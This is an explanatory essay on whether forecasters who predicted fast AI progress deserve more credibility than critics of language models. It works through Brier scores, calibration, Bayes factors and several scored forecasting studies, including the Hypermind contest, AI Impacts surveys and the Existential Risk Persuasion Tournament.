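# Whether accurate forecasts of AI progress earn their authors more credibility than critics who called language models stochastic parrots

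## The dispute and how a forecasting record is scored

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers measure what the models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real software problems, and a model's score is the share it fixes. Scores on many benchmarks have risen steeply since about 2020, faster than most computer scientists expected. Some people had predicted early on that AI would advance quickly, while others had described language models as systems that string words together without meaning. The dispute is over whether this progress is a reason to believe the forecasters over the critics.

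The forecasters include Ajeya Cotra, who researches the pace of AI progress, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly finishes near the top of forecasting competitions. Both came out of the community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort and that took an early interest in the risks of advanced AI. The best-known critic is Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote the 2021 paper that popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in that paper, has also criticised language models for years.

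Neither the critics nor the people who expect great things of technology are a uniform group. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus complained that AI 2027, a forecast of very fast progress, offered no references or metrics for its comparison with the industrial revolution, but he still allowed that it was "a conceivable scenario". In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu found that Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic, had been wrong on roughly every claim that had come due. Luu also recalled that his earlier review of well-respected futurists had found them generally wrong too, in their reasoning as well as their results.

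Whether the critics "dismissed" AI is in dispute. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, a summary of Bender's 2026 interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, she meant the metaphor for language models, not AI in general, and did not mean it as an insult. The stochastic parrots paper also dealt with environmental costs, bias, poorly collected training data and the risks of building ever larger models. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), a scholarly interview with her, likewise presents it as a paper about harms. Other people did use the phrase as a put-down. In *On being wrong about AI*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who took a position at OpenAI, remembers people "confidently ridiculing" him for failing to see that GPT-3 was just a stochastic parrot, no different from the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. But strangers' insults on a blog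 are poor evidence of what Bender predicted, and it is fairer to judge dated claims by named people or studies.

### A sceptic changes his mind

In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference at Google, where most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. In his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he complained that the movement was drifting from global poverty towards computer science research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse, and reported that several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. Scott Alexander replied on his blog Slate Star Codex that Matthews had the proportions wrong, citing a survey of 813 effective altruists in which 77 had given to the main AI risk charity and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation.

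That quarrel was about how to divide charitable money, and later events cannot simply prove such a claim right or wrong. But in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes that it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was mistaken about a question underlying it. The people he met disagreed with one another about the dangers, and two of those he remembers best, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, had not yet moved into AI safety full-time, so there was no single doctrine he should have adopted. But they were all open to the idea that AI could matter enormously and would probably improve fast. He had refused to take that idea seriously about a technology that did not yet exist. In 2015 nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI was still months from its founding.

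Matthews attributes the error to two habits of thought. He assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting to it. They were not, and he now thinks they were either bad at this sort of prediction or had little reason to attempt it. He also distrusted anything that resembled futurism. He still considers long-range speculation unreliable, and says it went badly wrong for the Extropians, an earlier circle of technological optimists, but that it worked "shockingly well in this case".

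He now trusts the community that was predicting transformative AI a decade ago "much, much more", citing recent forecasts. He writes that the predictions Cotra and Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 were "very, very accurate". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast very fast progress, got most things right. He projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026, but actual investment was heading for $650–700 billion.

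The recent forecasts are good evidence, but their record is more mixed than Matthews suggests. Cotra and Wildeford registered their predictions in a survey of 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* ranks them an impressive third and fourteenth. But in a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged her own answers more harshly than Matthews does. She judged herself somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and wrote that she "completely bombed" the revenue question. She expected the leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion a year, and they reached about $30.5 billion, a miss that Matthews concedes. Matthews also relies on Aschenbrenner, whose essay Harris (2026) graded in *How did Leopold do?* by having the language model Claude check its claims and a rival model, Gemini, criticise the result. Aschenbrenner's investment forecast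 did well, but his revenue forecast, unlike Cotra's, was too high. He predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and in March the best figure was $60 billion.

Matthews's essay relies partly on a link between two groups. The people at the 2015 conference staked their careers on AI but, as far as Matthews reports, did not give dates and numbers. Other people gave those nine years later, and the link is that both groups belong to the same broad community. Matthews calls trusting the community "a blunt heuristic", which is fair. He also discloses that he now works for the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which was already putting money into AI risk in 2015.

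Matthews's conclusion is modest, and few people could object to it. He is still extremely sceptical when someone predicts economic growth of 30% a year, but he once would have dismissed the prediction outright. He does not expect AI-directed robot factories in the desert any time soon, but he will listen if someone makes the case for expecting them. The claim that forecasters deserve more belief than the critics of language models is much stronger, and it needs more premises than Matthews supplies.

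### The argument in four premises

Credibility, in what follows, is the weight a listener should give a person's word on a question the listener cannot check. A track record is a set of dated claims, specific enough to be judged, together with how they turned out, misses included. With those two terms the argument from track record to credibility looks like this:

Premise 1: The forecasters' predictions came true more often than their rivals' did.

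Premise 2: Insight explains this better than luck, selection or influence.

Premise 3: The critics made contrary claims, and those claims failed.

Premise 4: Accuracy so far carries over to the questions now in dispute.

Conclusion: On the questions now in dispute, the forecasters' word deserves more weight than the critics'.

Matthews contrasts the AI people with his younger self and with mainstream institutions. He never mentions Bender or parrots, and he does not set the matter out in these four premises, but anyone who wants to use his essay against the critics needs all four.

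A higher rate of success is not enough by itself to show foresight, since luck or influence could also explain it. If thousands of people guess about the future of AI, some will guess well by luck, and a writer who looks for successful forecasters in 2026 will find them. This is selection after the fact, which means choosing whom to examine because their predictions are already known to have come true. Forecasters may also have helped bring about what they predicted. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj points out that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped invent the training method that turned raw language models into useful assistants, and that Amodei pushed OpenAI to build much bigger models. When people help build what they predicted, foresight is only part of the reason they were right.

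People most often skip the premise that the critics' claims contradicted the forecasts. A critic who said that language models would never pass a bar exam was wrong if they passed it. But if the critic said that models would reproduce the prejudices in their training data, the exam results have no bearing on that claim. In that case, the forecasters might still have gained trust without the critics losing any.

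Forecasters have mostly proved themselves by predicting things like benchmark scores a year ahead. People now argue about whether AI will cause mass unemployment or could escape human control, and being good at predicting benchmark scores may or may not make someone good at answering these questions.

### How to score a forecast

The modern practice of scoring experts' predictions owes a great deal to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent Cold War analysts contradicted one another about what was coming, and began collecting predictions that he could later check. The specialists' predictions were barely more accurate than random guesses. In later work, however, he found some people who were reliably good at forecasting, and named them superforecasters.

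The usual measure is the Brier score. Each forecast is a probability p between 0 and 1, and each outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²].

Lower is better. A perfect oracle scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Take two invented forecasters, Vera, who is bold, and Tom, who is cautious, and three invented events.

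| Event, by the end of the year | Vera | Tom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a certain medical exam | 90% | 60% | Happened |
| AI companies' revenue doubles | 80% | 60% | Happened |
| An AI agent runs a shop at a profit for a month | 70% | 40% | Did not happen |

Vera's squared errors are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.7² = 0.49. They add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. Tom is off by 0.4 each time, so each of his squared errors is 0.16 and his Brier score is also 0.16, slightly better than Vera's.

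Most people would remember Vera as the better forecaster, because she confidently called the exam and the revenue while Tom hedged, and hardly anyone writes a retrospective about a shop that did not make money. If the third event drops out of the record, Vera's score falls to 0.025 while Tom's stays at 0.16, which reverses their ranking. The definition of a track record therefore has to include the misses.

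Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily and also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose Vera privately believes that an event has probability q but announces p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. She gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hedging.

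Some projects convert the result to a scale that is easier to read. Harford explains that on the index of ForecastBench, a forecasting competition for AI systems, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always answered 50% would score 50. Those points fit the conversion 100 × (1 − √Brier), which would give Vera about 58 and Tom 60. The typical superforecaster gets 68.9, and ordinary human forecasts average 62.8. These figures don't show how Vera and Tom compare with superforecasters, because the questions differ. It is much easier to say whether Scotland will declare independence within a few weeks than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia in 2030 (both examples are Harford's), and a forecaster can get a good Brier score by answering easy questions. Comparing forecasters by score is fair only when they answered the same questions at about the same time.

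Forecasters can be judged separately on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% happen, so listeners can take that person's probabilities at face value. But calibration doesn't prove insight. Somebody who knows that it rains on 30% of days in a certain town, and says "30%" every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Measuring calibration also requires many predictions. Out of ten independent events at 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect seven to happen, but the standard deviation is about 1.4, so five or nine wouldn't be very surprising. With a hundred events, the standard deviation is about 4.6, which is small enough relative to the total for the test to start being informative. Hardly anyone in the argument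 about AI has a hundred public, scored predictions on the subject.

### Better than what?

Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as next year's top score on a benchmark. The error is the distance between the forecast and the result, and it means little until it is compared with the error of a simple method. Two standard methods are the no-change baseline, which assumes that next year's figure will equal this year's, and trend extrapolation, which assumes that the recent rate of change will continue.

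AI moves so fast that forecasters can usually beat a baseline that assumes no change. The survey that Cotra and Wildeford took part in, and that Epoch AI analysed, asked about the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The best score was 55.0% when the survey opened, the median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. The median forecast therefore missed by about 7 percentage points, and the no-change baseline by about 26. But while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model, o3, that scored 71.7%. With that as the starting point, the baseline misses by only about 9 points and the forecasters' advantage shrinks to about 2, so how much credit a forecaster deserves depends on when they answered.

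Trend extrapolation is the harder baseline to beat, and the forecasters did not always beat it. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI was $16 billion; the result was $30.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue was growing two- to threefold a year, but Epoch AI notes that the survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was nearer $6.4 billion. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low but closer than the median forecast. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the median forecaster expected the score to rise from 35% to 62%, but it reached 82%. One reason Epoch AI found in the written explanations was that people thought the benchmark was hard and lowered their forecasts instead of extrapolating the existing trend.

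A forecaster whose predictions match the trend line has shown good sense, more than the many people who expected progress to level off. But anyone could have made the same predictions by extending the line. To earn special credibility, a forecaster has to do better than that extrapolation, or see the trend before there are enough data points to establish it. If anything earns the forecasters of 2015 credit, it is that they saw the trend early.

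### Weighing one view against another

The Brier score grades a person. To ask how far an event should move a listener from one view of AI to another, the right tool is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable one view made the outcome than its rival did. For an outcome E and views A and B,

Bayes factor = P(E given A) / P(E given B),

and the rule for changing one's mind is

new odds of A against B = old odds × Bayes factor.

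Suppose view A is that AI will keep improving at its recent pace, and view B is that it will soon plateau. A listener initially thinks B is three times as likely as A, so the odds of A are 1 to 3, or 25% if these are the only two views. Then a model does something that was 80% likely under A and 20% likely under B. The Bayes factor is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 3, and the listener should now think A is about 57% likely.

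The result changes if A's rival is view C, which holds that scores will keep rising but that the models still do not understand anything. C gave the same event a 75% chance, so the Bayes factor of A over C is 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, and a listener who began with 25% credence in A ends at about 26%. However spectacular the event, it gives the listener almost no reason to favor A over C. Much of the heated argument over stochastic parrots comes from people who treat C as if it were B. Whether Bender and her colleagues held something like B or something like C has to be determined from what they wrote, not from benchmark scores.

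The same calculation can compare Vera and Tom. Vera gave the three outcomes that occurred probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and Tom gave each of them 0.6. Both products are 0.216, so the Bayes factor between them is exactly 1. Although Tom had the better Brier score, the three events together give no reason to prefer either forecaster's view of the world. Without the shop forecast, the factor would be 2 in Vera's favour.

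Multiplying probabilities like this assumes that the events are independent, which results on AI benchmarks are not. Epoch AI observes that scores on the five benchmarks in the survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of ability. Several correct benchmark forecasts in a single year may therefore be little more evidence of a forecaster's skill than one. If each of five results favoured the fast view by a factor of 2, multiplying them would give a factor of 32, but if all five reflect the single fact that models improved that year, the correct factor is much closer to 2.

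### Why a remembered opinion is not a track record

Scoring a forecasting record requires numbers, and most of the predictions people recall when judging who was right about AI had none. An argument over this problem broke out in May 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many of the early AI forecasters wrote. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical financial pundit who keeps announcing that something bad is brewing in the markets, adds that nobody can say when, and takes credit after every fall in prices. Nobody would call that a forecasting record. Jotto999 asked for forecasts that are registered in advance, clear enough for everyone to agree on whether the event happened, stated with probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out a fluke or selective examples.

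The target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s. That spring, forecasters on Metaculus, a public site that collects and scores probability forecasts, had abruptly moved their expected date for a weak form of general AI years closer, partly in response to Gato, a new DeepMind system. Yudkowsky mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and had earlier asked what the site's forecast would look like in three years. He had not published his own forecast on the question. When the date jumped again within a month, he claimed "a successful advance prediction".

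The comments under Jotto999's post show why it is hard to give credit for that claim. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten the remark. Another commenter, artifex, added that the estimate was so volatile that most forecasters would have expected a five-year shift at some point in three years anyway. The site's estimate did move in both directions, from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later back to March 2038.

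Yudkowsky had also claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate over whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. That debate has a transcript, but readers still disagreed about who did better. Zack M. Davis pointed to Hanson's prediction that AI able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, would arrive well before AI able to use random human writing. Language models seem to clearly refute that prediction. Paul Christiano thought Hanson's timelines were crazy and that Yudkowsky had the better argument about general-purpose methods. But he judged that Yudkowsky's central scenario, a tiny team taking over the world with AI, looked even less likely in an age of billion-dollar projects than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2. Even these well-informed readers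 could not settle the question, because nobody in 2008 had written down what would count as winning.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one scorable question, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky 16%, and Christiano said beforehand that he expected the result to be "mostly noise". AI systems reached the standard in 2025, which gives a Bayes factor of 2, weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Both had thought the event unlikely, so their Brier scores on it are very poor, about 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky.

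A month later, Garfinkel (2022) reported in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he had read through old papers, blog posts and mailing lists and found Yudkowsky's record worse than he had realised. Jotto999 shared the post approvingly, although most of its examples were loose verbal claims without probabilities. Rob Bensinger, who had defended Yudkowsky in the earlier thread, objected that it was a double standard to count vague failures against a track record but not vague successes in its favour. Jotto999 answered that Garfinkel's list was no forecasting record either, but that a man who keeps telling people how well he anticipates events invites them to bring up the times he did not. Garfinkel acknowledged that how he had found his examples affected how representative they were.

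Bensinger was right that any rule that counts correct predictions must also count incorrect ones, and that the same rule must apply to Bender and Marcus as well as Yudkowsky. His deeper disagreement with Jotto999 was over how much scored forecasts reveal about a thinker. He put a long list of scored predictions about AI benchmarks at perhaps 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well a person reasons on the subject, and took Jotto999 to be treating it as nearly all of the evidence. Bensinger's range seems too low for a listener who cannot follow the technical arguments and so has little else to go on. Someone who can follow them may reasonably rely on them instead, but has less need to consider anyone's credibility.

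The definition of a track record given above is looser than Jotto999's. It requires a date and a checkable claim but not probabilities, because requiring those would exclude nearly everything that forecasters or critics said before about 2020. For example, Ray Kurzweil's 2001 claim that people would have unbounded lifespans by 2011 can't be given a Brier score, but anyone can see that it was wrong. The looser standard still requires a grader other than the forecaster or his admirers. Kurzweil's fans credit him with 86% accuracy on a well-known set of predictions, but Luu checked the same set and found 7%.

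Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, made one of the more sensible remarks in the 2022 thread. He believed that his forecasts about artificial general intelligence were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but wrote that he had hardly any track record to show for it and did not expect anyone to take his word. He added that it was reasonable for outsiders who did not know the literature to defer to Metaculus instead of to him.

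## How accurate groups of AI forecasters have been

Kokotajlo's advice to defer to Metaculus was sound only if the site's forecasts were accurate, and in 2022 there was little evidence of how accurate they were. Several organisations have since scored whole groups of AI forecasters. These studies are the fairest test of the first premise, that the forecasters' predictions came true more often than their rivals' did, because the organisers recruited people before anyone knew the outcomes and so could not leave out those who turned out to be wrong. There are still few such studies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

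None of the organisers recruited a team of language-model critics. The studies compared groups of AI forecasters with generalist forecasters, members of the public, people who expected slower progress, and simple rules such as extending the trend. Doing well against all of these doesn't show that a group forecast better than critics such as Bender or Marcus.

### Two exams that fell early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. The two still discussed are MATH, a set of problems from contests for the strongest US high-school mathematicians, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from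 exams ranging from high school to professional training.

Both looked very hard at the time. Computer science undergraduates got between 40% and 90% on MATH and the best model got about 7%, according to a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, reported that accuracy rose only slowly as models got bigger. It concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms and not just scale. Anyone who extended that trend would have forecast a low score.

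The contestants' forecasts were too low. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, where GPT-3 had scored 44%. The actual records were 50.3% and 68%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reported that both results lay far out in the tails of the contestants' probability distributions, meaning they had thought such scores very unlikely.

Some of this was bad luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if Google had waited another day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the contestants' longer-range forecasts were also too slow. They didn't expect AI to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected it so soon. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a good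 forecasting record and a particular interest in AI. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that team's forecast for 2026.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range contestants could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but probably not the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a contestant who later co-wrote AI 2027, commented that even without the limit, his 95th percentile would very likely have been below 50.3%.

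Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had no registered predictions to check. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following year, along with his reasoning. By the end of June 2023 the best results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Both forecasts were very good, though this was only two questions. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer, and the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his forecasts, and he had pointed out that simply combining two existing models ought to give 74.2%.

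In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt became more hopeful about experts. The bad predictions he remembered from colleagues had come from hallway conversations, while the experts' forecasts in this case were written down, with a small reward for being right. He also allowed that experts who register forecasts may be better than those who don't. Some people can also see the answers early. One contestant commented under the post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public.

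### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

Researchers had made many predictions, but about tasks rather than benchmark scores. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads surveys at the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 researchers who had published at the leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. After ChatGPT came out, Scott Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged the panel "just right". Its median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The panel had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander gave that prediction full marks.

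Levermore (2023) scored the same survey more formally. The researchers had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, only a little better than answering 50% every time, but it would have been worse if they had shifted all their forecasts earlier or later. Levermore thought his rounding method was a little unfair to the researchers, so their real accuracy may have been somewhat better.

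The panel's forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, but the errors differed by field. Cotra and Piper noted that robots and game-playing programs had improved more slowly than the panel expected, while AI had improved faster at language and programming. The 2016 researchers therefore underestimated progress on the abilities that matter most to the argument about stochastic parrots.

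Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly new respondents, and this time the forecasts were very inaccurate. All nine milestones that were reached came before the median forecast date. Some had been reached before the survey went out. For example, a poker program had beaten champion players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected that to happen in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey ended, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

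Alexander suspects that many respondents in both surveys chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of calculating a date, perhaps six years for something difficult that people were already working on. Six years happened to be about right for several language tasks in 2016, but it was far too long in 2022. The data partly fit this explanation, because the typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years if everyone had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if everyone had kept the same date.

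If he is right, the good result of 2016 was partly luck, and it looks worse now anyway. That panel's median date for AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, which nobody could mark wrong when Alexander did his grading. AI was proving such theorems by 2026, forty years before that date. Grace herself writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys that researchers' answers change with the wording of the question, and differ so widely that individual respondents must on average be fairly inaccurate, however accurate the group's combined judgement is.

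### Progress away from the benchmarks

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Even in Steinhardt's first year, progress on one of the four benchmarks was slower than the contestants expected. That benchmark measured how well image classifiers handle pictures subtly altered to fool them, which is more a test of reliability than of ability.

Results were also mixed on a larger set of questions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with 111 questions, due between six months and more than six years later. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each result fell within the crowd's probability distribution,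 because the quantities were too different to summarize with a single median. He found no overall bias towards predicting faster or slower progress. But the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and these errors roughly cancelled out. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though by no more than chance could explain.

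Prieto had doubts about reading this as AI advancing quickly on tests while the rest of the world fails to keep up. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI, and the number of papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference deadlines than on how well a field is doing. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

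The crowd's overall accuracy was poor. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored zero or lower. The prize money evidently didn't help much. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on an earlier, smaller set of AI questions. This favours the specialists, but the average covers only eleven questions, which were different from the tournament's and possibly easier.

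### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made it possible to compare people who know AI with people who are good at forecasting, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. From June to October 2022, 169 people, divided roughly equally between superforecasters and experts in various fields, answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked in four stages, first alone and then in discussion, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

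Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts on the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters much more than the experts. In July 2025, for instance, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Christiano's 8% looked poor given the result, but it was close to the experts' figure.

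However, superforecasters and experts working within their own field were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and these experts were both much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

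Results on some of the other questions help explain why the experts did better on AI but only matched the superforecasters overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These were not the experts who forecast AI. But if specialists generally expect more from their own technology than outsiders do, their forecasts will look better than outsiders' when it takes off and worse when it stalls. The AI experts may have done better partly because the technology they worked on took off.

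Typical individuals in both groups also did not beat the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many of the questions favoured such rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

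The organisers had also hoped to learn whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term dangers, and found no clear link.

### What the four AI results are worth

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four AI results that the institute highlights. The Bayes factor from the previous section measures the difference for each result. It is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

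| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold standard | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Actual score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Actual score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Actual score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

If the four results were independent, the factors could simply be multiplied together:

3.7 × 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 ≈ 65.

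A listener who began undecided between the experts' view of AI and the superforecasters' would end up more than 98% sure of the experts'. That is far too strong, because the same general improvement in language models lifted all four scores. The correct calculation for several linked results is

P(all four) = P(first) × P(second given first) × P(third given first two) × P(fourth given first three).

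A superforecaster who gave the MMLU result a 7.2% probability would surely have given it a much higher one after learning the MATH result. An expert would have done the same, and the ratio between the two groups' probabilities would then likely be much closer to 1. We can't calculate these conditional probabilities from the table, but an invented example shows how much they could matter.

Suppose everyone in the tournament thought that AI progress would be either fast or slow. If it is fast, each of the four results has a 90% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 2% chance. The experts give the fast world 25% and the superforecasters give it 10%. The probability of any single result is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 24% for the experts, and by the same sum about 11% for the superforecasters. Those are close to the real averages over the four results, 24.6% and 9.7%. But the probability of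 getting all four is

experts: 0.25 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.164

superforecasters: 0.10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066

since the slow world adds practically nothing. The Bayes factor is 0.164/0.066, or 2.5, and the undecided listener ends up about 71% sure. The true figure is probably a bit higher, because no single cause ties the four results together so tightly, but it should be much nearer to 2.5 than to 65.

Even that modest figure needs some discounting. The group of AI experts was small. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only nine of them answered one of the tournament's AI questions, compared with more than thirty superforecasters. The experts' lead may also have come partly from knowing about a recent result that the superforecasters had apparently missed. Steinhardt found that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score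 in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts but were still behind the experts at the end.

So the tournament supports a limited form of the first premise. AI experts expected more progress than skilled generalists did, and they were closer to the truth. But the results still surprised the experts, who on average had given them only about a 25% chance.

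### Did people who expected fast progress forecast better?

Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed are much closer to the community Matthews admires than the AI experts in the tournament, who were not chosen for expecting fast progress. AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, explains in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) that it recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and kept the survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would exist by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

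The forecasters had to predict what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a human expert.

| Benchmark | What it tests | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
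| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than anyone's forecasts for MATH in 2022. The median was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and clearly too low on only two. Before the survey closed, o3 had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so that forecast is less impressive than it looks, though it appears to be the best of the five. The RE-Bench result may be too low, because Epoch AI had no scores on it for some of the strongest models of late 2025.

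The respondents did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They underestimated the leading companies' revenue, with a median forecast of $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern. Before the survey, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that 2% would do so by the end of 2025, but the result was about 0.6%. Some respondents had expected job losses and worries about safety to push the number up sharply. This combination of errors would be odd if the respondents were just promoting the technology.

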